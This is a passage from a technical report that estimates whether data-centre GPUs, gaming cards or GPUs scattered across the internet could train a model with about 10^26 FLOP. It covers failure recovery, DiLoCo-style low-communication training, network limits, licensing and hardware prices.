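The number of spare servers needed depends mainly on how long repairs take. On Delta, a faulty A100 server was out of service for 0.88 hours on average, which made each server available 99.4% of the time. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 of Delta's H100s, with recovery taking 2.2 hours. The job needed 5% more GPUs to keep running 99.9% of the time, or 2% more if recovery took five minutes. In an earlier version of their study, they put availability at 99.5% and estimated that a different hypothetical job would need 5% to 20% more GPUs.

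Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare servers, because random variation evens out. At Delta's availability, about 73 of the 12,875 servers in a fleet of 103,000 A100s would be out at any time, and 100 spares (0.8% of the fleet) would almost always be enough. If servers failed at RSC-1's rate and each failure took a server out for a week, the fleet would need about 660 spares, or 5% (own calculations, assuming independent failures). Owners of V100s may need more, since new parts are no longer easy to buy, but they could take parts from retired servers.

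### Training that continues after a failure

Spare servers do not help the rest of the fleet while it waits for a restart. Salpekar and colleagues therefore let the other replicas continue training when one fails. Meta's method divides a fleet into 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand GPUs each and works as follows:

1. The replicas combine their gradients after every step, as in ordinary data parallelism.
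2. If a GPU stops responding for 60 seconds, the others drop its replica from the group. Replicas that received all the gradients update their weights and continue, and any that did not must catch up later.
3. The failed replica gets replacement GPUs and restarts.
4. At the start of a later step, it copies the current training state from healthy replicas while they train on new data.
5. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero and applies the same combined update as the others. All the replicas then have identical weights, and the returning one resumes training.

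Nvidia's NCCL library cannot remove a member from the group without a restart, so Meta's engineers wrote a replacement in which the CPU controls which replicas take part and the GPUs move the data.

In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after each failure from ten minutes to three. With a failure every 18 minutes, that raised the share of productive time from 44% to 80%. The 18-minute figure, which the paper gives both as an estimate and as production data, may be too pessimistic. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a fleet this size would have a failure only every 50 minutes, and even ordinary ten-minute restarts would leave it productive about 80% of the time (own calculation).

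Dropping a replica changes the amount of data in each step, which could affect the model. Meta found no significant loss of quality in tests on 256 GPUs, which it extrapolated to larger fleets, though training became somewhat less steady. Lowering the learning rate when a replica was missing steadied the training.

The method uses more GPU memory because every replica must store the full training state. If the replicas split the optimiser's data among themselves, losing one would also lose its share of the data. The example model therefore needs 180 A100s per replica rather than 46, or 460 V100s rather than 115. Meta reduces the GPU memory needed by keeping some of the data in the servers' main memory, from which a GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte. Owners of older servers could do the same.

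With Meta's three-minute delays and 15 replicas, and each failed replica out of the run for ten minutes, 103,000 A100s would be productive about 79% of the time at RSC-1's failure rate, so the 90-day run would take about 113 days. The 257,000 V100s would be productive only about 51% of the time and take about 176 days (own calculations). The V100 fleet would gain most from detecting failures faster, since the 60-second timeout accounts for a third of the delay. Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication method, goes further by letting replicas train separately for many steps.

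Another approach is to do some of the work more than once. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each part of the training data to several groups of servers. When one group fails, the others reorder their work to supply the missing gradients. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with traditional replication, in which whole groups duplicate one another's work. But the method multiplies the computation by two to three, so a fleet that is productive 79% of the time without it would lose far more than it gained. It could make sense for a very large V100 fleet with slow restarts, which would otherwise spend two-thirds of its time recovering.

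## Gaming cards in data-centre racks

The fleets examined so far consist of chips built for data centres. Gaming cards attract buyers because they offer a lot of computing power for little money. According to a 2023 analysis of frontier training, the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, had more processing power than an A100, the chip OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4. It cost about a tenth as much, $1,599 compared with roughly $15,000.

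That comparison makes the gaming card look better for training than it is, because it uses 8-bit speeds of 661 trillion operations per second for the RTX 4090 and 624 trillion for the A100. The A100 reaches that speed only with 8-bit whole numbers, which developers rarely use for training. The RTX 4090's figure comes from keeping running totals in 16 bits. Training normally uses 32-bit totals, because a matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products and a 16-bit total loses the small ones to rounding.

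The RTX 4090's speed in 16-bit arithmetic halves from 330 TFLOP/s to 165 when totals are kept in 32 bits, and the earlier chip counts used the lower figure. For 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals, *NVIDIA Ada GPU Architecture* (2022) listed 661 TFLOP/s, but *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025) lists 330. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the halving an artificial limit. In 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals, the RTX 5090 runs at 210 TFLOP/s, while the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same generation, runs at 504.

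At 2023 prices, an RTX 4090 cost a fifth as much per operation as an A100, even in ordinary 16-bit training (own calculation).

### What the cards lack

The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no NVLink, so all traffic between cards crosses PCIe. Nvidia's standard driver also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so one card has to copy its data into the server's main memory for the other to read. Luo and colleagues measured the effect on servers with eight RTX 5090s by comparing these standard transfers with direct transfers enabled by modified software.

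| Measurement | Through main memory | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| One card to another, both directions | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay per transfer | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| Combining data across 8 cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| Combining data across 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

Even the direct route is less than a fifth as fast as the A100's NVLink.

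The cards also have little memory. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes software that works around this by recomputing activations and moving the optimiser's data, and if necessary the weights and gradients, to the server's main memory. It can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one 16 GB card, using about 54 GB of main memory. The software also moves data with the GPUs' built-in copying hardware instead of Nvidia's NCCL library. On four RTX 4090s, this raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. It made almost no difference on four L40S cards, which are professional GPUs that allow direct transfers.

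Gaming cards may lack protection against memory errors. Nvidia's 2022 specifications list error-correcting memory for the L40, a data-centre card from the same generation as the RTX 4090, but do not mention it for the 4090. The owner of a large fleet of gaming cards would need at least weekly memory tests like High-Flyer's.

Nvidia's software licences also restrict the use of gaming cards in data centres. The *NVIDIA Driver License Agreement* (2025) allows the use of GeForce software, which gaming cards need, only on cards the user owns, and excludes "datacenter deployment". It also forbids commercial hosting and bypassing technical limits in the software. The separate *License For Customer Use of NVIDIA GeForce Software* has the same exclusion but permits blockchain processing in a data centre. It does not cover the sale of the hardware. Neither text defines a data centre. A user who breaks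 the terms loses the licence and must stop using the software.

These terms have had some effect. Luo and colleagues blame them for RTX 5090s not being widely available for public rental, and they withheld the details of how they enabled direct transfers between servers. But *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) gives a price of $2.32 an hour for a server with eight RTX 4090s. The licence is a contract with Nvidia, so it will probably deter a large American company more than a buyer Nvidia cannot easily sue.

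### Rebuilt cards from Chinese workshops

Demand for gaming cards in AI servers rose sharply in 2026. By mid-September, dealers were putting RTX 5090s into servers in bulk, and the cheapest in the US cost over $5,000, compared with $1,999 at launch, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). By late October, prices for custom models started at $8,500 and Nvidia had reportedly halted production, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026).

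The same article, which summarises a Tom's Hardware report, describes a leaked video from Chinese workshops in which workers remove the processor and memory chips from RTX 5090s and solder them onto server cards. Each server card has a blower, a fan that pushes air out of one end, so several cards can sit side by side. The estimate of thousands of conversions a day is based on that footage. At 2,000 a day, the workshops would take about 11 weeks to convert the 153,000 cards needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of training (own calculation).

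Some workshops also add memory. The Russian news report *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае* (Dexter, 2026) mentions RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB and RTX 5080s with 32 GB, twice the normal amounts. With 48 GB per card, the number of RTX 4090s needed to hold the example model of 0.91 trillion parameters would fall from about 610 to 300. The links would be no faster, but each server would hold twice as much of the model.

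Dexter mainly discusses an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory for $3,900, an offer that may be too good to be true. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* puts the price at 65% of an ordinary RTX 5090's. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, questions both the price and the specifications. In November, a 96 GB card was found in a PC offered to business customers in China. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports that it is probably built on a version of the RTX PRO 6000, which sells for at least €16,500. The article describes 16 memory modules of 3 GB each, which total only 48 GB unless the other side of the board holds another 16.

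### What gaming cards have trained

Gaming cards in a single machine can use a good share of their peak arithmetic speed. The table gives measured utilisation, including a result from *Asuka-FM* (2026) for an image model. For runs that mix 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, the researchers weight the peak by the share of work done in each format. The speeds for Schultheis and Alistarh's runs and the utilisation on 96 cards are this report's calculations.

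| Source | Cards | Model | Arithmetic | Speed per card | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asuka-FM* | 1 RTX 4090 | Image model | 16-bit peak | 84 TFLOP/s | 51% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 1 RTX 4090 | 7 billion parameters | 16-bit | 117 TFLOP/s | 71% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 16-bit | 107 TFLOP/s | 65% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | Mostly 8-bit | 165 TFLOP/s | 51% |
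| Luo and colleagues | 24 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | Mostly 8-bit | 238 TFLOP/s | 73% |
| Luo and colleagues | 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | Mostly 8-bit | 192 TFLOP/s | 59% |

These figures are well above the 40% assumed in the earlier chip counts, but the workstation results do not carry over to a large fleet. Schultheis and Alistarh's machines each processed about 500,000 tokens per step, which gave them plenty of arithmetic to do while data moved to and from main memory. If all the machines in a run shared 16 million tokens per step, only 32 of them, with 128 cards in total, could each process 500,000 (own calculation).

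Luo and colleagues' run is more informative because it used several servers joined by a fast network. They trained Puro-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days. Each server had eight RTX 5090s and a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand connection. They used pipeline and data parallelism, and avoided tensor parallelism because it would have required too much communication over PCIe. The model performs about as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model from 2024. The run used about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or one six-thousandth of 10^26 (own calculation).

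The speed per card fell by 19% when the number of cards rose from 24 to 96. The amount of text per step stayed the same, so each card had less arithmetic to do between exchanges of gradients. If a large fleet could still sustain 192 TFLOP/s per card, about 67,000 RTX 5090s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (own calculation).

Part of that speed comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which made training 1.36 times faster for a model of this size. In smaller trial runs, it reduced quality about as much as losing 2% of the compute would. Schultheis and Alistarh measured gains of about 50% on larger models, well short of the theoretical doubling. They warn that low-precision methods often work in short training runs but fail in longer ones.

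Software written for data-centre chips can perform very badly on gaming cards. *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost* (2025) proposes updating one block of a model's parameters at a time, so that the cards hold gradients and optimiser data only for that block. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut training costs to about 33% of the ordinary method's on A100-class clusters, and to 2.6% on RTX 4090 clusters. The ordinary method must therefore have wasted most of the RTX 4090s' time.

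### How much network a large fleet needs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the largest efficient run, applied above to V100s, also gives a rough limit for servers with eight RTX 4090s each. The estimates below are this report's own and assume a three-month run and a model with about 100 layers.

| Network card per server | Smallest efficient tile | Limit at 4 million tokens per step | Limit at 16 million tokens per step |
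|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 141,000 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 200 Gb/s | 70,500 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 400 Gb/s | 35,200 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |

A network four times as fast raises the limit 256-fold, while changing the cards has a much smaller effect. With 400 Gb/s per server and 4 million tokens per step, eight A100s have a limit of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, lower than the RTX 4090s' because faster chips need more data to stay busy. The RTX 5090's extra speed alone would also lower its limit to about 2 × 10^26, but its memory bandwidth, 78% higher than the RTX 4090's, brings it back up to about 6 × 10^26.

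The formula is least reliable for slow networks. At 100 Gb/s, engineers would keep each layer within one server, as on Fire-Flyer 2's network, and exchange only gradients and pipeline data between servers. In a 90-day run on 153,000 RTX 5090s, with 16 million tokens per step, each step could take 6.8 seconds. Each server would have to send about 31 GB of gradients and 10 GB of pipeline data in that time.

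At full speed, the exchange takes 3.3 seconds on a 100 Gb/s network and 0.8 seconds at 400 Gb/s. Real transfers are slower. In Luo and colleagues' tests, servers with 400 Gb/s connections combined data at 19.9 GB/s, about 40% of the network's rated speed. At that rate the exchange takes 2.1 seconds, or 4.7 seconds if the data has to pass through main memory. A 100 Gb/s network also running at 40% of its rated speed would need 8.3 seconds, longer than the whole step (own calculations). So a fleet with 400 Gb/s connections could keep up, especially since much of the exchange can happen during the backward pass, but one with 100 Gb/s connections could not.

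The formula also ignores slow traffic inside the server, where eight cards would have to share each layer through tensor parallelism. The example model would lose proportionally less time to this than Puro-2B, because its layers are far wider and the cards do more arithmetic per exchange. For one passage of 4,096 tokens, eight RTX 5090s running at 60% of their peak would need about 190 milliseconds for a layer's arithmetic. At the speeds Luo and colleagues measured, the exchanges would add 100 milliseconds through main memory or 54 with direct transfers, reducing utilisation to about 39% or 47% respectively. For RTX 4090s, whose PCIe links are half as fast, utilisation would be about 33% or 42% (own calculations).

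Traffic between servers would compete for the same PCIe links, and failures would take up more of the training time. The 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier chip counts is therefore optimistic for gaming cards, and 30% is a safer assumption. At 30%, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 204,000 RTX 5090s or 260,000 RTX 4090s. Nobody has published measurements that would test these estimates from a training run on even a hundredth of that many cards. The RTX 5090s would fill 25,500 servers, more than three layers of High-Flyer's 40-port switches can connect, so the builder would need larger switches or a fourth layer.

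### Who would choose them

Whether gaming cards are a bargain depends heavily on when someone buys them. The next table shows each chip's price divided by its peak throughput (own calculations). The H100 price, from late 2025, is the one Schultheis and Alistarh use.

| Chip and date | Price | Price per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2023 | $15,000 | $48 |
| RTX 4090, 2023 | $1,599 | $10 |
| RTX 5090, at launch in 2025 | $1,999 | $10 |
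| H100, late 2025 | $30,000 | $30 |
| RTX 5090, September 2026 | $5,000 | $24 |
| RTX 5090, October 2026 | $8,500 | $41 |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered three times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. By October 2026, someone paying $8,500 for the card got less arithmetic per dollar than an H100 buyer had a year earlier. At that price, 204,000 cards would cost $1.7 billion before servers and networking (own calculation), though an order that large would have pushed the price up further.

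Gaming cards are still cheaper to rent. Eight RTX 4090s cost $2.32 an hour, compared with $8.16 for eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* reports that its software trained every model tested more cheaply on the RTX 4090s. At $2.32 an hour for eight cards and 30% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $163 million on RTX 4090s. On A100s at 40% utilisation, it would cost about $400 million at the hourly price of $1.79 per card that Luo and colleagues found on a rental site in August 2026 (own calculations). But the RTX 4090 price is for a single server, and nobody rents out hundreds of thousands of these cards on a 400 Gb/s network.

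A developer free to buy any chip would have little reason to use gaming cards, because H100s can do the same work with a fraction of the chips and about a quarter of the power, using standard software and a licence that allows it. Gaming cards make more sense for someone who cannot get the newest data-centre chips. Luo and colleagues chose them partly because policy and cost had put Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips out of their reach. A buyer in this position would still have to obtain more than 25,000 fast network cards and the switches to connect them, which are data-centre products.

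## Training over the internet on scattered GPUs

An organiser could connect GPUs already in homes, offices and small data centres over the internet, instead of buying gaming cards and a fast network for them. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is several thousand times slower than the 400 gigabits per second that each server in a large fleet of gaming cards would need.

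Ordinary data parallelism is impractical at this speed. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take 5,000 years. Every participant has to transfer two 32-bit numbers per parameter at each step, which takes about eight days, and the run has about 235,000 steps. Even this estimate assumes that each participant can hold the whole model, which would take about 450 RTX 4090s (own calculation).

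### Merging less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from 2023 that lets replicas train separately and merge only occasionally. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as follows:

1. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ, and each gets its own share of the training text.
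2. Each replica trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser and ends up with its own weights, θₘ.
3. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, θ − θₘ, and the replicas average these differences into a single update.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser applies this update to θ. It uses momentum, which means that it also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.
5. All the replicas copy the new θ and begin another round.

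With a full-sized outer step and no momentum, merging would just average the replicas' weights. The DiLoCo paper found that momentum produced much better models. In its experiments, replicas trained for up to 500 steps between merges with only a small loss of quality. Merging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts traffic 500-fold.

The basic method sends everything at the end of each round, and the chips wait while it does. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and merges them one at a time while training continues. It also sends 4-bit numbers, and needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

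DiLoCo needs little enough bandwidth to link data centres, but not homes. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and found that ordinary data parallelism needs 324 Gb/s for the chips to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo needs 1.7 Gb/s if the replicas merge every 300 steps, which is still 28 times the speed of a home uplink. For the chips to compute 95% of the time, DiLoCo needs 28 Gb/s.

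### Sending smaller updates

Developers can also compress each update by storing every number in fewer bits (quantisation) or sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest (sparsification). Both methods discard information, so each replica records what it left out and adds it to its next update.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used all of these techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters, merging every 30 steps. It divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

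Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 Mb/s and downloads to 500 Mb/s. Seventy seconds seems too short at those speeds, because a compressed update of about 2 GB takes 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants takes ten minutes. The figures would fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. If they applied to the participant as a whole, its GPUs would compute only about two-thirds of the time, compared with the reported 94.5% (own calculations).

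Compression also makes larger models possible on the same links. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. According to Epoch AI, stronger compression could have allowed a model eight times larger, trained with 64 times the compute. Communicating while training continued could have quadrupled that compute. Together, these changes would have brought the run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (own calculation), less than a sixth of 10^26.

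### Splitting the model between homes

DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model. The training state of a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 TB, the combined memory of 48 RTX 4090s (own calculation), so someone with a single gaming card cannot take part. Pipeline parallelism avoids this requirement by giving each participant only a few layers.

The 2023 system SWARM keeps several copies of each pipeline stage on different machines. If one machine slows down or leaves, the others send its work to another copy. The method suits wide models because arithmetic grows faster than traffic as layers widen. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, reports in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that such methods trained models with 1.3 billion parameters over 200 Mb/s links at about half the normal speed.

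For larger models, the links are still far too slow without compression. An RTX 4090 can hold the training state of about 1.5 billion parameters. At 40% utilisation, it performs 66 trillion operations per second. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, so the card can process about 7,300 tokens a second. If the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits, the card has to send 524,288 bits per token, half for the forward pass and half for the error signal it sends backwards. A 60 Mb/s uplink can carry only about 114 tokens a second, which is 64 times too slow (own calculation).

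The gap narrows if each card does more arithmetic per token. One layer of a model this wide has about 3.2 billion parameters, more than twice what the card can hold. Moving the optimiser's data to the computer's main memory makes room for the whole layer on the card. The card then processes about 3,400 tokens a second, and the link is only 30 times too slow (own calculation).

Pluralis reports a 100-fold compression of this traffic, which in theory would close either gap. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how the compression works in Pluralis-8B, a model that represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. The engineers designed the layers so that everything the layers add to this list is a combination of about 50 fixed patterns. The sending machine subtracts the parts of the list that the receiver already has and sends only the amount of each pattern, from which the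 receiver can rebuild the list exactly. This design restricts the model, leaving only 8.6 billion parameters to train where there would normally be 12 billion. Pluralis also sends the compressed values as 32-bit numbers, so the saving over the 16-bit values in the example is only 50-fold, slightly short of the 64-fold gap.

Long pipelines create another problem that compression does not solve, because each card works on a different passage of text. If each of the 195,000 RTX 4090s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days had one passage of 4,096 tokens, together they would be working on 800 million tokens at once. That is 50 times the 16 million tokens per step in the earlier example (own calculation), so the model would learn inefficiently. Tensor parallelism would reduce the number of tokens in progress, but internet links are much too slow for it. The cards could instead train with slightly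 outdated weights, but this would lower the model's quality somewhat further.

### What internet runs have trained

Volunteers have been training small models on their own hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one volunteer run that took 22 days and would have taken a server with eight V100s over three months. The table shows three larger runs.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
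|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 60 contributors at a time, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own machines | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |

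In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind, but it used only 1/210 of 10^26 FLOP (own calculation, using the 6ND rule). The model did about as well on benchmarks as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text.

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used data-centre chips, with eight fast GPUs in each server. They are good evidence that servers can train a model together over slow links, but little evidence about whether gaming cards in homes could.

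Covenant-72B's network was also slower than Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The reported batch sizes and round lengths imply an effective speed of only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 22% utilisation of the B200s. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 47 years (own calculations).

Letting anyone with suitable hardware join Covenant-72B added overhead, because its organisers had to guard against bad or copied work. A validator tested whether each participant's update improved the model on a small sample of text, and rejected updates that did not seem to come from the assigned data. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but only 16.9 had their updates added to the model. Part of this surplus was deliberate, so that replacements were ready when someone left.

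Pluralis-8B is the closest test of training on scattered gaming cards. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 outside machines took part. Of these, 55% had gaming cards (RTX 4090s or 5090s), 22% had data-centre cards (L40S), and the rest had workstation cards.

The run still depended on a data centre, where Pluralis's own machines handled the first and last of the seven pipeline stages alone. Those two stages took 30% of the network's total peak throughput (own calculation). Pluralis's machines also helped with the five middle stages and did all the averaging of weights. Many contributors were probably not using home computers either, since their machines needed at least 80 GB of main memory and the median machine had 504 GB, far more than an ordinary gaming PC.

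The machines averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background, to keep the copies of each stage similar. A full pass over the weights therefore took 400 steps. In separate tests on a smaller model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging.

Avraham and colleagues report 24% utilisation for the whole network. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak chip throughput as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model. The model's error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre, but the reference run used the same compression, so the comparison does not show how much compression reduced quality.

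Contributors' machines left 607 times in about five weeks, so the average stay was 3.4 days. In Meta's larger A100 cluster, each chip failed once every 3.4 years on average. If 195,000 cards left as often as the contributors' machines, one would drop out every 1.5 seconds. At the speed of Pluralis-8B's network, 10^26 FLOP would take about 350 years (own calculations).

### The price of many replicas

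A larger network of GPUs needs either more replicas or larger ones, and adding replicas makes DiLoCo less efficient. Charles and colleagues measured this with up to eight replicas, by the model's loss on unseen text. Compared with ordinary training, eight replicas raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters and by 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training and four did slightly worse.

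Even a small increase in loss takes a lot of compute to offset, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to reach the same loss. Extending the trend to 10,000 replicas gives a factor of six, assuming that the compute needed grows as M^0.195, where M is the number of replicas.

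The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a somewhat higher price:

loss ∝ N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is proportional to the square of the parameter count. Keeping the loss constant with M replicas therefore takes M^0.24 times the compute needed with one, or about 1.6 times for eight replicas and 9 times for 10,000 (own calculation).

Tests with more replicas suggest that both extrapolations may be too optimistic. In *LACCO* (2026), the loss of a model with 134 million parameters rose by 7% between 2 and 16 replicas, compared with the 2.4% that the formula predicts. The researchers kept most settings constant, so better tuning might have helped. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 replicas. At 128, the loss of a model with 178 million parameters was 16.5% higher with DiLoCo than with ordinary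 training. Under Charles and colleagues' scaling law, that gap is equivalent to a more than 20-fold difference in compute (own calculation). IsoLoCo, which merges the updates differently, reduced the gap to 9.7%. These models are tiny, and DiLoCo works better with larger ones, but nobody has shown how well a trillion-parameter model would train with hundreds of replicas.

If each replica of the 0.91-trillion-parameter example takes 610 RTX 4090s, a fleet of 195,000 holds about 320 replicas. Under Epoch AI's rule, training with that many replicas would take three times the compute. Adding cards to supply it creates more replicas, which raises the factor to four, or about 790,000 cards for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation (own calculation).

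### Sites with different chips

The penalty is much smaller for an organisation that has older chips in a few data centres and can make each site one replica. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google, adapts DiLoCo to sites that run at different speeds or break down. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the others. A central program collects fragments of the weights from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for slower ones if there is time, and merges the fragments. Learners that have processed more text since the last merge have more influence on the result.

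In one test, eight learners used two generations of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest ran 18% slower than the fastest. The researchers added a further 10% variation in speed. When all the learners had to wait for one another, they spent 84% of their time on useful work. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 100%, and the resulting 2-billion-parameter model did about as well on benchmarks. Without the short wait for slower learners, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

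An 18% difference is small compared with the gap between a V100 and an A100, but the owner could even out the speeds by giving each V100 learner 2.5 times as many chips as each A100 learner. The software can also use chips that are free for only part of a run. In a simulated test, quadrupling the number of learners for part of the run shortened training by 38%. Ordinary data parallelism gained only 20% from the same chips because it lost time to reorganising and communicating.

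Decoupled DiLoCo also loses less computing capacity when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, eight learners kept 88% of the fleet's capacity in useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop and restore groups of chips. Failures at these rates barely changed the benchmark scores of a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Training that model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP (own calculation), so the evidence on quality comes from a run far smaller than 10^26 FLOP.

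*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post (Douillard, 2026), reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across data centres in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The 0.91-trillion-parameter example would need about 1.6 Gb/s in each direction at every site if the sites exchanged 4-bit updates every 300 steps, with each step taking 7.6 seconds (own calculation). Data centres can get such connections, so the distance between sites is a much smaller obstacle for A100 fleets than for cards in homes.

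### Reinforcement learning

Scattered chips are better suited to reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training run (pretraining) to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make the better ones more likely. Most of the chip time goes into generating the attempts. Each machine can do this on its own and send back only text, which takes up kilobytes instead of the gigabytes of a weight update. The machine also needs memory for the weights but not for gradients or the optimiser's data.

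The machines still have to download new weights as the model changes, but they can keep working during the download. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they generate attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five updates old while the newer one downloads. Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines contributed, and that generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights. The developers increased this ratio by discarding problems on which all the attempts scored the same, since the model can't learn from these.

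At that ratio, scattered machines could do 80% of the computing while a conventional cluster did the rest. In a 10^26 FLOP run, the cluster would still need to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's whole training run. Large models are also hard to fit on home computers, since the 16-bit weights of the 0.91-trillion-parameter example fill 76 RTX 4090s (own calculations). Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single location.

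### Who would supply the chips

Epoch AI concludes that internet training is probably feasible even at the scale of the largest current models, but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips this decade. It draws a comparison with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 8 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation. About 15,000 RTX 4090s have the same peak throughput (own calculations), so a volunteer network could match Folding@home with far fewer machines today.

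Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will supply when they are paid. Epoch AI values Bitcoin miners' equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The miners' machines would be useless for this, because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic. Mining is also easier to spread around the world than AI training, since the machines hardly need to communicate.

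In 2024, Long argued more hopefully from the example of Bitcoin that a network that paid its participants could gather more computing power than any single company. Bitcoin miners used about 17 GW on average in 2022, roughly 90 times what 195,000 RTX 4090s would draw with servers and cooling (own calculation). Participants could use cheap electricity in remote places, and their machines could be slow or often idle, as long as enough of them joined. Small, specialised models could attract the first participants and pay for the network's growth.

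Pluralis's 2026 run gives some support to both views. Demand exceeded its capacity, and it turned away most applicants because it allowed only about 60 outside machines at a time. But only 612 different internet addresses tried to join during the whole run, while a fleet of gaming cards would need hundreds of thousands.

The compute used in the largest internet runs has grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI calculates that the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. At 20 times a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^26 FLOP much sooner, around the start of 2028 (own calculation). However, the recent records came from servers full of H100s and B200s. Pluralis's public run in 2025 trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, only slightly smaller than its 2026 model.

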